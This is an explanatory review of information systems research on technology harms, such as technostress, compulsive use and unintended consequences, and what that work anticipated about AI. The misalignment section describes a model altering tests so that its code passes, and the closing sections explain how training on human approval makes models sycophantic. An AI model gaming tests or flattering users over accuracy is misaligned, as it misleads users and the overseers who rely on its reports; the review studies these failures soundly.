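# What two decades of research on harms from information technology anticipated about AI

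## How information systems research came to study harm

Information systems (IS) research is the academic study of how organisations and people adopt and use information technology (IT), and of the effects. Most of its scholars work in business schools. They usually study a whole *sociotechnical system*, such as a payroll program together with the clerks who run it, the managers who ordered it and the rules it enforces. Since the 1990s a minority of these scholars have studied the damage such systems do, including stress, compulsive use, lost skills, new kinds of error, wrongful automated decisions, exposed data and gamed measures. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI models have since spread through offices, hospitals, schools and homes. Some of the harms that people now attribute to them sound much like those found in the earlier research. Others have no obvious precedent there,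 especially those in which an AI system works towards something its makers did not want.

In 2007 a group of senior scholars within the Association for Information Systems (AIS), the field's professional body, named a "basket" of six leading journals. They added two in 2011 and three more in 2023. According to AIS, the aim was to make tenure and promotion cases more consistent. The eleven journals now include *MIS Quarterly*, *Information Systems Research*, the *Journal of the AIS* and the *European Journal of Information Systems* (AIS, 2023). To find out what the field has studied, scholars usually count articles in these journals, most often in the eight on the 2011 list.

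### A field that took the manager's side

For most of its history, information systems research looked for benefits. Clarke and Davison (2020), in *Through Whose Eyes?*, trace this focus to the field's beginnings. Until the mid-1970s, only government agencies and large corporations had computer systems, and researchers looked at those systems as managers and executives did. By 1980 researchers were also studying individual users, and they added partner firms and customers as networks spread, but their viewpoint changed much less than their subject matter. Shortly after 2000, some prominent scholars proposed narrower boundaries for the field. One proposal, to study only work that relies on IT, would have excluded technology in the home and most of what people do with it as consumers or citizens.

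Clarke and Davison use the term *system sponsor* for the organisation that builds a system, commissions it or is meant to benefit from it. They argue that much of the research treats the sponsor's interests as goals and everybody else's as constraints. Their example is research on markets in personal data, which includes many laboratory experiments on how a company can most cheaply persuade consumers to give up some privacy, but few on what consumers stand to lose. The people with the weakest claim on researchers' attention are those affected by a system they never use, such as someone looking for a flat who is affected by a tenant database. Clarke and Davison call them *usees*, a term from the 1980s.

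Jia, Davison and Clarke (2018) give the full counts behind the criticism in *Researcher Perspective in the IS Discipline*. They took the 659 refereed articles that the eight journals published in 2001, 2008 and 2015, set aside 111 that addressed only other academics, and classified the remaining 548. Of these, 491 (90%) took only the sponsor's perspective. On a separate measure, 511 (93%) dealt with economic interests such as cost, revenue and growth, 37 with social ones such as wellbeing and fairness, and none with the environment. At least 454 articles (491 + 511 − 548) must belong to both groups, so between 83% and 90% of the classified articles took only the sponsor's perspective and dealt with economic interests.

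These percentages are best treated as approximate. The team that devised the classification also applied it, and for most articles the coders read only the title and abstract. Authors rarely state whose side they are on, so the coders usually had to infer it. Jia and colleagues warn against generalising from three separate years. The sponsor-only share also fell, from 94% in 2001 to 85% in 2015, largely because researchers had begun to study social media and online communities. Still, only very large classification errors would overturn a majority of this size.

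It is less certain why this preference persisted. Clarke and Davison think it did because doctoral students learn the trade from articles written in the sponsor's interest, and later reward similar work as reviewers, editors and members of appointment committees. Their explanation is plausible, and the use of the journal list in promotion cases would strengthen the effect, but nobody in this debate has tested it. Jia and colleagues leave open whether the pattern is deliberate or accidental.

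A researcher who takes the manager's side can still report harm, because an exhausted employee produces less and an employer has reason to want to know that. But this viewpoint affects which harms the researcher reports. Managers already take an interest in harm that shows up as lost productivity or a failed project, while harm to somebody outside the organisation, which costs the sponsor nothing, is easier to overlook.

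### The dark side of IT use

Some scholars studied harm from information technology long before the field had a name for it. Tarafdar, Gupta and Turel (2015) recount this early work in *Special Issue on “Dark Side of Information Technology Use”*. In 1988 Shoshana Zuboff described how systems that automatically record each task give managers a new means of controlling workers. Others wrote about anxiety when using computers, the rigidity of computer-run factories, and the loss of contact between colleagues under electronic monitoring. By 1996 the computer scientist Rob Kling was writing about lost jobs, stolen identities, ergonomic injuries and accidents caused by software.

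Tarafdar and colleagues use *dark side of IT use* as an umbrella term for negative phenomena that accompany IT use and can damage individuals, organisations or societies. The definition is very broad and explains nothing on its own. The more useful idea in their editorial is that the benefits of IT "contain the seeds" of the damage. Flexible software, for instance, lets people improvise uses its designers never planned. A program for testing a network's security works equally well for breaking into one. Digital work also produces data as a by-product, which is cheap to store and analyse and can be used to improve a service or to put its users under surveillance. On this view, IT can cause harm even when nothing malfunctions. Tarafdar and colleagues expected more such harm as IT became easier to use and spread from the supervised office into every part of life.

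Pirkkalainen and Salo (2016), in *Two Decades of the Dark Side in the Information Systems Basket*, measured how much of this research had reached the eight leading journals. They read the titles and abstracts in every issue from January 1995 to August 2015, because a keyword search would have found only the phenomena they already knew about. They found 106 articles that mentioned any negative effect on an individual, and kept 37 after a closer look. They excluded articles that, for example, dealt with stress at work but did not treat IT as a cause, or presented IT as the remedy.

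All but three of the 37 fell under four headings:

| Phenomenon | Meaning | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Technostress | strain from having to cope with IT | 14 |
| IT anxiety | fear or unease about using IT | 10 |
| Information overload | more information than a person can process | 6 |
| IT addiction | compulsive use that the person cannot control | 4 |

The remaining three concerned the burden of working from home, the burden of managers' electronic monitoring, and loneliness among users of social networks. According to Jia and colleagues, the eight journals published around 3,000 articles over roughly this period, so about one article in a hundred concerned the dark side. Pirkkalainen and Salo's summary of the 37 studies has an entry under mitigation for only nine.

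The scope of the review accounts for part of this scarcity. Pirkkalainen and Salo counted only effects on individuals and excluded people who acted with malicious intent, reasoning that such people already know harm may follow. Two of the four papers that Tarafdar and colleagues introduced in their special issue deal with such deliberate conduct, one on illegal file sharing and the other on employees who abuse company computers. The review also left out work on organisations and on society, though there was little of the latter. Tarafdar and colleagues called harm to society largely unexplored.

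Gimpel and Schmied (2019), in *Risks and Side Effects of Digitalization*, objected to this narrowness and tried to compile a fuller list of harms. They combined the academic literature with a year's issues of *TIME* and *Der Spiegel*, two workshops with scholars of ethics and law, and interviews with five experts from other disciplines. The harms they identified affect individuals, families, organisations, relations between organisations, and the state. They found that earlier reviews had missed machine-learning algorithms too complex for people to understand or control properly, which might come to discriminate against some groups, and corporations powerful enough to suppress competition and regulation. By 2019 the field therefore had a much longer list of harms than the four headings suggest, but the research behind it was very uneven. Technostress had been studied in a body of surveys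 and experiments, while some of the newer items rested on a magazine article or an expert's remark.

### Unintended, unanticipated, or neither

Tarafdar and colleagues describe the negative effects of IT as largely unintended and unforeseen by designers, and Pirkkalainen and Salo use almost the same pair of words. The two properties often occur together, but they are different. An *unintended consequence* is an outcome the actor did not aim at, whether or not anyone foresaw it. An *unanticipated consequence* is one the actor did not foresee. For example, managers who want shorter calls may install software that times call-centre staff to the second, even though they know morale will suffer. The damage to morale is then unintended but anticipated.

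The American sociologist Robert Merton made the subject famous with a 1936 article on *unanticipated* consequences, which he attributed to causes such as ignorance, error and the pull of short-term interests. Later writers mostly said "unintended" and used the word for both unintended and unanticipated consequences. Benbya, Strich and Trieu (2025), in *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research*, found the same confusion in information systems research. They searched titles and abstracts in the leading journals, up to November 2024, for phrases such as "unintended consequences" and "unexpected outcomes". Only 15 articles had such consequences of IT as their main subject, four of them about algorithmic systems. Many of the studies they reviewed did not clearly define the term, and they single out just one, on electronic health records, for a robust and explicit treatment. They blur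 the two meanings themselves, first defining unintended consequences as neither anticipated nor intended and later insisting that the two be kept apart.

The figure of 15 is consistent with Pirkkalainen and Salo's 37, because a keyword search for "unintended consequences" can miss studies of technostress that don't use the phrase. Also, not all unintended consequences are bad. Benbya and colleagues cite research in which sending prescriptions electronically unintentionally gave pharmacists more responsibility and professional influence.

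Their most serious complaint is that IS researchers usually examine such consequences only after they have surfaced in practice. They also write that researchers tend to treat each one as an isolated case, and they propose guiding questions to make the work more forward-looking. If they are right, the field rarely tried to predict anything, and its value for AI depends on whether a mechanism identified in one technology also applies to another.

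Ciriello, Mathiassen and colleagues (2025), in *Compassionate Digital Innovation*, object to the word "unintended" itself. They argue that harms such as algorithmic discrimination and precarious platform work are symptoms of how institutions distribute power and money, and that calling these harms unintended protects those who profit. In one of their examples, banking and government services have moved online, and people who cannot manage the websites turn to public libraries for help. Agencies now routinely send people there and record a gain in efficiency, while underfunded libraries do the work. Parvin and Pollock (2020), writing in science and technology studies, had already argued in *Unintended by Design* that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns.

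Ciriello and colleagues read 116 papers selectively to challenge assumptions, and did not count how often anyone uses the word as an excuse. Their argument is strongest for effects that are foreseen but not intended. An agency that routinely refers its clients to the library plainly knows where the burden has gone, even if it never wanted that result. The argument is weaker for effects that nobody could reasonably have expected, and such effects do exist. Tarafdar and colleagues cite earlier work for the point that neither designers nor users can foresee every negative consequence of a system.

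They also criticise colleagues who want a balanced account of benefits and harms. Yoo, Henfridsson and colleagues had taken that position a year earlier in *The Next Frontiers of Digital Innovation Research* (2024). Some of them had helped to found the study of digital innovation around 2010, hoping that ordinary people would create new products on open technical foundations. In 2024 they conceded that a handful of platform companies had captured most of the value, and they listed fake news, declining mental health among the young and the electricity demand of data centres among the harms. They argue for balance because they think benefit and harm have common roots. When engineers split a product into layers that anyone can recombine, many people can invent things, but whoever controls the connections between the layers can dominate them all, so a researcher who studied only the inventions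 or only the domination would misunderstand both.

Ciriello and colleagues argue that talk of balance and optimism plays down the harm to vulnerable people and obscures who is responsible. They also argue that such critiques do not reach the systemic roots of harm. This second criticism seems only partly fair, since control over the connections between layers is clearly a systemic cause. In describing a track at its 2025 conference, AIS still called for "a more cautious and balanced view" of digitalization, expressly including AI.

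The disagreement matters for prediction. If an institution causes a harm because it gains from it, an observer who knows the incentives can expect the harm again when the institution buys a new technology. Classifying the harm as an accident gives the observer no basis for that prediction.

### Misalignment

In all of this research, only people have intentions, and the system either serves or frustrates them. *Misalignment* is a different kind of failure, in which an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers or users did not want. "Pursues" here describes behaviour that steers towards a result, and implies nothing about consciousness. Misalignment can arise because developers train a modern AI model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust a very large number of internal values until the model scores well on examples or tasks, but a model that scores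 well does not always do what they had in mind. For example, a model that is rewarded whenever its programs pass their tests may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to alter the tests. This failure would involve neither a programming error by the developers nor bad motives in the user.

The field's own literature on the dark side of AI started from a different assumption, that AI systems work towards goals people have already set. The 2022 editorial *Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and ‘the dark side’ of AI*, which introduced a special issue of the *European Journal of Information Systems*, defines AI by its ability to learn from data in order "to achieve predetermined organisational and societal goals". Under that assumption, the remaining concerns are biased data, opaque decisions, unclear accountability and careless or hostile use. These are real problems, and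 the editorial discusses them at length. It mentions the loss of control over AI only as one of the fears behind a public debate and does not explain how it would happen.

### What counts as anticipation

An earlier study anticipated a harm from AI if it meets three conditions:

1. It appeared before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.
2. It names a causal step, and not just a worry. It explains how some feature of a system, or of the way people use it, leads to a particular kind of damage.
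3. Someone has since observed that same step in a deployed AI system, meaning one in actual use by people or organisations as opposed to one under test.

Without such an *anticipation test*, almost any old warning would count as anticipating AI. A scholar who wrote in 2005 that new technology might harm people's wellbeing would have been right whatever AI had turned out to be. The definition of the dark side has the same weakness, because it covers every possible harm and so predicts no particular one. Gimpel and Schmied's overview of harms to society is a clearer case. It lists an "artificial intelligence singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI improves beyond human control, in the same table cell as hate speech on social media, and gives no mechanism for it. They acknowledge that their method leans partly towards "vague perceptions of potential risks". If people did one day lose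 control of an AI system, that entry would look prophetic, but nobody could have learned from it what to watch for.

Tarafdar and colleagues draw an account of the American mortgage industry from work published in 2014. Lenders adopted standardised software to approve loans. The software made them more efficient, but it may also have contributed to laxer standards, more lending to risky borrowers and quicker trading in the resulting debts, and so to the financial crisis of 2008. The account is tentative, but an investigator could look for the same sequence of events in a bank that now uses AI to approve loans. The account meets the first two conditions, and whether it meets the third depends on what the investigator finds.

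The third condition requires the same step because different causes can produce similar outcomes. Suppose a theory holds that technology exhausts people by interrupting them, and suppose that employees who work with an AI model are exhausted. If they are exhausted from checking its output for mistakes, the theory has not predicted their trouble, even though a survey would record the same complaint. Failing the condition does not prove a theory wrong, because the step may occur where nobody has looked yet.

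The cutoff is November 2022 because after that anyone could learn about the faults of chatbots from the newspapers. It is an imperfect cutoff, since organisations had been using earlier kinds of AI for years. The 2022 editorial describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew in less than 24 hours, after users had taught it racist and misogynist phrases. Anyone who warned of abusive chatbots after that was partly describing something that had already happened.

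The "two decades" are 1995 to 2015, the period Pirkkalainen and Salo covered. This report also includes work published between then and November 2022, which provides much of what the field knows about algorithms that make decisions about people. A correct prediction from 1999, when researchers typically studied office programs or company databases, is more impressive than one from 2021, when they could already observe machine learning in use.

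## Stress and overload from technology at work

The clinical psychologist Craig Brod coined the word *technostress* in 1982. According to Pirkkalainen and Salo, he meant an inability to deal with new technology in a healthy way, which locates the problem in the person. Information systems researchers later adopted a psychological theory that locates it in the relation between the person and the situation. Under this theory, the same software can exhaust one employee but not another, depending on how each judges the demand and what help they can get.

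### From demand to strain

Tarafdar, Cooper and Stich (2019), in *The Technostress Trifecta*, describe a process in four steps. It begins with a condition of the technology, such as constant connection or frequent breakdowns. The person judges how much this condition demands of them (*primary appraisal*), and a demand that seems to exceed their means becomes a *stressor*. They also judge what options and resources they have for dealing with it (*secondary appraisal*), which influences what they do about it (their *coping response*). The last step is the outcome, or *strain*, which may be exhaustion, job dissatisfaction or a bodily change measurable in a laboratory.

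*Crossing to the Dark Side* (2011), an article on 233 users of workplace systems, opens with several short cases. In one, a university secretary had to use a new program for managing student records that had a daunting number of features and crashed repeatedly. She got little help from IT staff and took early retirement. With good support, she might have struggled for only a month and stayed in her job.

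Researchers have studied stressors and strain much more than coping. Tarafdar, Cooper and Stich searched leading journals in several disciplines for the years 1995 to 2016 and kept 27 articles, only three of which dealt with coping. In one, employees who felt overburdened by security rules disengaged from them. An employee who copes this way may feel better while the employer's data become less safe.

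### Five sources of technostress

Two surveys established the list of five stressors from which most later work started: *The impact of technostress on role stress and productivity* (2007), by Tarafdar and colleagues, and *The Consequences of Technostress for End Users in Organizations* (2008), by Ragu-Nathan and colleagues. To measure these stressors, researchers ask employees how far they agree with a series of statements, usually on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The sample statements below come from a later survey of salespeople, reported in *Technostress* (2015), by Tarafdar, Pullins and Ragu-Nathan.

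| Source | The demand | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | working more and faster because of technology | "I am forced by this technology to do more work than I can handle" |
| Invasion | being within reach at any hour, so that work enters private time | "I feel my personal life being invaded due to this technology" |
| Complexity | spending time and effort on systems that are hard to learn | "I need a long time to understand and use new technologies" |
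| Insecurity | fear of losing one's job to people who understand the technology better | "I feel constant threat to my job security due to new technologies" |
| Uncertainty | constant changes and upgrades that make experience obsolete | none (omitted from this survey) |

The 2007 survey covered users in 223 organisations. Those who reported more technostress also reported lower productivity and more *role stress*, meaning that they faced excessive or contradictory demands at work. In the 2008 survey of 608 people, those with more technostress were less satisfied with their jobs and, as a result, less committed to their employers.

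The relationship between technology stress and job performance is real but small. Tarafdar, Pullins and Ragu-Nathan distributed 500 questionnaires to salespeople at three companies that sold to other businesses, and got 237 back. The average stress score was 2.64, slightly on the "disagree" side of the midpoint. Salespeople whose stress score was one standard deviation above average rated their own sales performance about 0.15 standard deviations lower (coefficient −0.147). The simple correlation was −0.17, which means stress and performance shared about 3% of their variation. Because each person answered only once, the survey cannot rule out that poor sales lead people to resent the software.

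### What training and support achieved

The same surveys covered three kinds of help: training and knowledge sharing, technical support, and involvement in choosing and introducing new systems. Among the salespeople, those who had more help reported slightly lower stress (a coefficient of −0.151). Multiplying this by the coefficient for stress and sales performance gives a benefit to performance through lower stress of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for a manager to notice. Help was much more strongly related (0.347) to how inventively salespeople used technology for their customers.

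The 2008 data suggest something similar. Employees with more help were more satisfied with their jobs, and those with more technostress were less satisfied (coefficients of 0.351 and −0.153). Ragu-Nathan's team also tested whether help weakened the effect of technostress, first overall and then in fifteen narrower combinations, such as technical support against overload, and found no statistically significant buffering effect. So a given amount of technostress went with about the same loss of satisfaction whether or not employees had good support.

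Confidence with technology is a more disputed remedy. Tarafdar, Pullins and Ragu-Nathan expected stress to do less harm to salespeople who trusted their ability to use the software. They found that confident salespeople performed better in general, but did not find that confidence weakened the effect of stress. *The Technostress Trifecta* nevertheless cites the study as evidence of this buffering effect. *Does Technology Matter?* (Busse, Busse and Schumann, 2022) did find one in a nationally representative sample of 1,145 employees. People whose work had intensified through digital technology were more dissatisfied with their jobs, but less so if they were confident in their digital skills. This result probably deserves more weight, because buffering effects are hard to detect in a sample as small as the first study's 237. The two studies measured different outcomes, though, so both may be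 right.

*Crossing to the Dark Side* reports that older employees experienced less technostress than younger ones, and that men experienced more than women. It attributes the age difference to older employees having been with their organisations longer and probably having more say over which technology they used and how fast they had to learn it. According to the article, these differences may be peculiar to its sample. If this explanation is right, control over the pace of change matters more than familiarity with computers.

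### Information overload and interruptions

The overload entry in the list of five combines several problems that can occur separately, including information overload and *interruptions*, which are events that draw attention away from a task. A phone call can interrupt somebody who has very little to read, and a 400-page report can overload somebody whom nobody disturbs. Both problems can start the process that ends in strain, but they call for different remedies, such as a filter that removes useless messages for information overload and an hour without notifications for interruptions.

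Tarafdar and colleagues point to distraction-conflict theory to explain why interruptions are a burden. An interrupted person cannot attend to both things at once and has to divide attention between them. In one case in *Crossing to the Dark Side*, a purchasing manager whose employer has given her awards for responsiveness needs about 15 minutes to get back into a task after answering a message. By then, another message has often arrived.

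Experiments on interruptions have produced conflicting results. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted tasks in less time without loss of quality. They compensated for the interruptions by working faster but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports that interruptions made people slower and had no effect on stress. The amount of harm must depend on factors such as the task and the kind of interruption, so a general claim that interruptions cause stress is too strong.

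The result from Mark and colleagues is awkward for research that takes the manager's side, because an employer who measured only speed and quality would have concluded that interruptions were good for the work.

Giving people more control does not reliably reduce stress. In *Interrupting the Workplace*, Galluch, Grover and Thatcher (2015) tested several kinds of control in an experiment on interruptions. Control over resources weakened the link between strain and feeling overloaded, but strengthened the link between strain and feeling torn by conflicting demands. Outside the laboratory, interruptions also intrude on private time. In *Worker stress in the age of mobile technology*, Ahuja, Tams and colleagues (2020) propose that too many interruptions create conflict between work and the rest of life, especially when messages arrive after hours, and that this conflict affects how people use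 technology for work.

### Stress with a good side

The outcome of the four-step process need not be bad. A nurse may see a demanding new records system as an obstacle, or as a chance to become better at the job. For *The Bright and Dark Sides of Technostress*, Califf, Sarker and Sarker (2020) interviewed 32 nurses about the technology they used and then surveyed 402 nurses employed in the United States. They separated *challenge* stressors, which people see as an opportunity to achieve something, from *hindrance* stressors, which get in the way. Several challenge stressors were associated with positive psychological responses, and several hindrance stressors with negative ones. These responses were related to job satisfaction and to whether nurses intended to leave.

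In *Techno-eustress creators*, Tarafdar, Stich and colleagues (2024) have since studied what produces the positive kind of stress, which they call techno-eustress. Distinguishing it from the negative kind corrects a bias, since earlier researchers had mostly asked about threats and so could find only harm. It also makes the theory harder to test. If the same demand can lead to exhaustion or to enthusiasm, researchers have to say beforehand which demands people will see as hindrances, and why, because otherwise any result would fit the theory.

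### The five sources and generative AI

*Generative AI* means models that produce text, images or program code on request, and ChatGPT is the best-known example. The surveys of 2007 to 2021 meet the first two conditions of the anticipation test because they came early and identify causal steps. They cannot meet the third on their own, because their respondents had not yet worked with generative AI. But they describe each step precisely enough that one can look for it in an office that now uses AI.

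The old form of overload returns if AI lets people finish work sooner and their managers then assign them more. The findings of Mark and colleagues are a reason to look closely at this possibility. A trial that times employees with and without an AI model could record a gain in speed but miss the effort behind it, so it would also need to measure strain.

**Invasion** depends on other people's expectation of a quick reply. A chatbot that waits for a question creates no such expectation. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps by using software tools, might do so if it works through the night and stops whenever it needs somebody's approval. In that case the step would be the same one that researchers described for email and smartphones. (Some of them also count electronic monitoring as a form of invasion.)

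**Complexity** is the source of stress most likely to have weakened. Much of the older strain came from menus, jargon and manuals, but people can give an AI model instructions in ordinary sentences. Fewer employees should therefore agree that they need a long time to learn the technology. However, it can still be hard to judge whether an answer is right, because that requires knowledge of the subject, which no software course teaches. The old statements about complexity do not cover this difficulty.

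**Insecurity** has changed its meaning. In the original list, it meant the fear of losing one's job to colleagues who were better with computers. That fear also applies to colleagues who are more skilled with AI. Fear of the AI system itself is different, but researchers had described it by 2021. *The Digital Stressors Scale* (Fischer, Reuter and Riedl, 2021), which set out to update the 2008 survey, tied insecurity to doubt about which tasks and skills would be automated. It started with 15 kinds of stressor and ended with ten after its statements were tested on 1,998 people representative of employed Americans. An employee can agree with the older statement about a "constant threat to my job security" because of either fear, so the older scale does not distinguish between them.

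**Uncertainty** seems to apply very well to AI. Suppliers replace their models often, and instructions that worked with one model may work less well with the next, so users keep losing the experience they gained with the old one. But the evidence that constant change does much damage was weak from the start. In the 2008 data, uncertainty had practically no relationship with job satisfaction once the researchers took support into account, with coefficients between −0.01 and 0.03. The 2015 survey left it out on the grounds that salespeople, who often work away from the office, are less exposed to upgrades. Uncertainty may well recur with AI and still do little harm.

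### The burden of checking

The list has no entry for the work of checking whether a system's output is true. Fischer and colleagues came closest with *unreliability*, which in their starting list meant technology that does not behave as expected, for example by responding slowly or breaking down. Users notice a breakdown at once, but a false statement in a well-written AI report looks like the true statements around it. A careful reader therefore has to check them all, even when the report turns out to contain no errors.

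This burden may fall on someone other than the person who used the AI. Suppose an employee uses a model to write a ten-page market analysis in a few minutes and forwards it without reading it. A colleague then spends an afternoon tracing its figures and has to redo two of them. A study of AI users would record the time the first employee saved. The colleague, who may never have opened an AI program, is a usee in Clarke and Davison's sense.

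Technostress research is poorly suited to identifying this colleague. Ragu-Nathan and colleagues defined technostress as stress that users experience from their *own* use of technology, and many statements in their scale refer to a technology that the respondent operates. A survey by Ayyagari and colleagues (2011), reported in an article also titled *Technostress*, would do somewhat better. One of its statements on work overload is that technology creates many more requests, problems or complaints in the respondent's job than there would otherwise be. The colleague could agree with that, but so could somebody with too much email. A researcher would still have to ask how long the colleague spent checking, whose work it was and whether an AI model had written it.

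## Compulsive use and systems that please their users

Compulsive use starts with technology people enjoy, unlike technostress, which comes from technology they would often rather use less. As early as 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum compared programmers who could not leave the machine alone to compulsive gamblers. Information systems researchers took much longer to study the problem. According to *Directing Technology Addiction Research in Information Systems* (Serenko and Turel, 2022), the field's eight leading journals had published only one article that touched on the subject before 2011, a 2007 piece that briefly discussed online gambling. The four addiction studies that Pirkkalainen and Salo found were all surveys about leisure use, and only one examined remedies.

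### How enjoyment becomes compulsion

*Integrating Technology Addiction and Use* (Serenko and Turel, 2015) lists six symptoms by which the field recognises technology addiction. The technology dominates a person's thoughts and actions, and using it lifts their mood. They need more of it to get the same thrill, and they feel bad when they cannot have it. It interferes with other tasks, and their attempts to cut down fail.

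Compulsive use begins with a reward. An enjoyable visit to a site makes another visit more likely, and after enough repetitions a person may open the site whenever they are bored, without really deciding to. Turel and Serenko (2012), in *The benefits and dangers of enjoyment with social networking websites*, surveyed 194 users of social networking sites. Enjoyment was associated with high engagement, which a site's owner wants, but also with a strong habit and, through habit, with addiction. Self-control can still interrupt the habit, so Turel and Qahri-Saremi (2016), in *Problematic Use of Social Networking Sites*, traced problematic use to an imbalance between two mental systems, one that produces the urge and one that restrains it. Data collected at different times from 341 Facebook users supported this model.

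People often keep using a system even when they can see the damage. Researchers had usually assumed that people decide whether to use a system by judging how useful, enjoyable and easy to use it is. In a 2011 study of the auction site eBay, Turel, Serenko and Giles proposed that addiction changes those judgements, which would explain why people carry on. For example, a compulsive bidder may justify the hours already spent by deciding that the site must be very useful, and then notice mainly the evidence that supports this opinion.

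Two surveys, of 132 and 223 eBay users, fitted the idea. People with more symptoms rated the site as more useful (coefficients between 0.15 and 0.23) and more enjoyable (0.19 to 0.28), and higher ratings on both went with a stronger intention to keep using it. When Serenko and Turel repeated the study in 2015 with 186 American students, most of them Facebook users, the links between symptoms and ratings were stronger, at 0.32 to 0.34 for usefulness and 0.31 to 0.37 for enjoyment. At the highest of these figures, a student whose symptoms were one standard deviation above average would, through these two ratings, have an intention to keep using the site about a quarter of a standard deviation above average.

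But it's not clear that these judgements were distorted. The surveys recorded how useful people thought the site was, with no independent measure of how useful it was to them. Perhaps the people who got the most out of eBay were also the most likely to become hooked on it. The coefficients would then look the same, even though the users' opinions were accurate.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

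Psychiatrists accept that a person can be addicted to an activity as well as to a substance, but they have been cautious about which activities count. The current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, includes gambling, leaves out shopping, sex and exercise for lack of evidence, and asks for more research on internet gaming. Critics of the word "addiction" say it stigmatises users and implies they are helpless. Politicians have also overreacted to electronic games in the past. In 1981 the Philippines banned them by presidential decree, and the British parliament rejected a bill to license Space Invaders by 114 votes to 94.

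Serenko and Turel defend the word "addiction", though they would accept "excessive use" if researchers defined it by the same six symptoms. They don't think long hours are enough to show addiction, since many people may have played video games for much of the day during the COVID-19 lockdowns and cut back easily afterwards. They also reject "compulsive use" as a synonym, because it covers only one of the symptoms.

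A weakness in their position is that they describe addiction as a possible mental disorder, which has to impair a person's life to a clinically significant degree, but also treat it as a continuous quantity that anybody can have a little of. The students in the 2015 survey used their site for an average of 44 minutes a day. A survey like that can show how mild symptoms vary among ordinary users, but it provides little evidence about people whose lives are seriously impaired. "Compulsive use" is the more modest description of what most of these studies measured.

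Serenko and Turel also want colleagues to write "addiction to Facebook use" instead of "Facebook addiction", since people become addicted to an activity and could pursue it on another device or site. They add that the popular phrase shifts blame from the person to the system and its provider. But the provider may deserve some of the blame if it designed the system to be hard to stop using.

### Features that hold attention

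Serenko and Turel trace the design explanation to a 1983 book on video games by Loftus and Loftus, which identified features that keep people playing, including rewards that vary in timing and size, instant gratification, and levels that become steadily harder. Irregular rewards are especially effective because any attempt might bring one, so there is never an obvious moment to stop. The feed on a social networking site is similar, since the next post may be dull or enjoyable.

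A company can develop such features without a theory of addiction. It can show two versions of a page to different users, keep the version they spend more time on, and repeat the process.

Research on manipulative interfaces looked more closely at companies' design choices. In 2010 the designer Harry Brignull coined the term *dark patterns* for interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Addiction surveys asked users about themselves and could seldom identify the feature responsible, whereas a dark pattern is visible on the screen, so a critic can point to it and a regulator can ban it. Looking for such features works best when somebody chose them and many users see much the same thing.

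### Heavy use of chatbots

A chatbot can offer a reward that a feed cannot, because it responds to what the user has just said. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They had registered their questions about voice and topic in advance, as *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) documents.

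People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people. These results account for each person's starting level on all three measures. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of time, so the trial can't show that the extra time caused the harm. People whose month went badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day with a maximum under 28, and 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, one designed to act as a friend or partner.

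The random assignment gives firmer evidence about design. People assigned to the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day in conversation, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes in the text group. But for the same amount of time spent, the voice group was less dependent than the text group (a coefficient of −0.11 on a five-point scale). This comparison is hard to interpret because the voice lengthened the conversations, so adjusting for time excludes any harm from the added minutes. Still, a feature that increases use does not necessarily increase dependence to the same degree.

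Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell very slightly across the whole trial. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Studies of companion chatbots suggest that comfort and dependence can increase together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises several of them. One found a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. A survey that measured only loneliness would count them as a success. Another study found that people emotionally dependent on the companion app Replika felt intense loss after the company changed or ended the relationship.

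### How training on approval produces flattery

*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an example from a 2026 study. Somebody asked whether it had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on the forum Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home because there were no bins. OpenAI's model GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and criticised the park.

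Developers can produce this behaviour without wanting it, through a common method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*:

1. They start with a model that can answer a question in many ways. If the user has made a mistake, some answers will go along with it and others will correct it.
2. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Some choose the more agreeable answer, perhaps because it seems kinder or because they share the mistake.
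3. The developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices and express them as a score.
4. They adjust the first model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the last step makes things worse. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers to a question earn one score and all correcting answers earn another. If *d* is the advantage of agreeing and *β* is the strength of the training, then:

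new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(*βd*)

Suppose a model goes along with a certain mistake 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), and agreement scores one point higher than correction. With *β* = 1 the rate rises to 40%, and with *β* = 2 it rises to 65%. If correction scores higher, *d* is negative and the same training makes the model more truthful. If the model never agreed with the mistake before training, the rate stays at zero.

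To test how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Public reward models scored 64 replies to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring reply from more attempts increased sycophancy, while on the others it reduced it. So human approval favours the truth more often than not, at least on factual questions, but the exceptions are common enough to matter.

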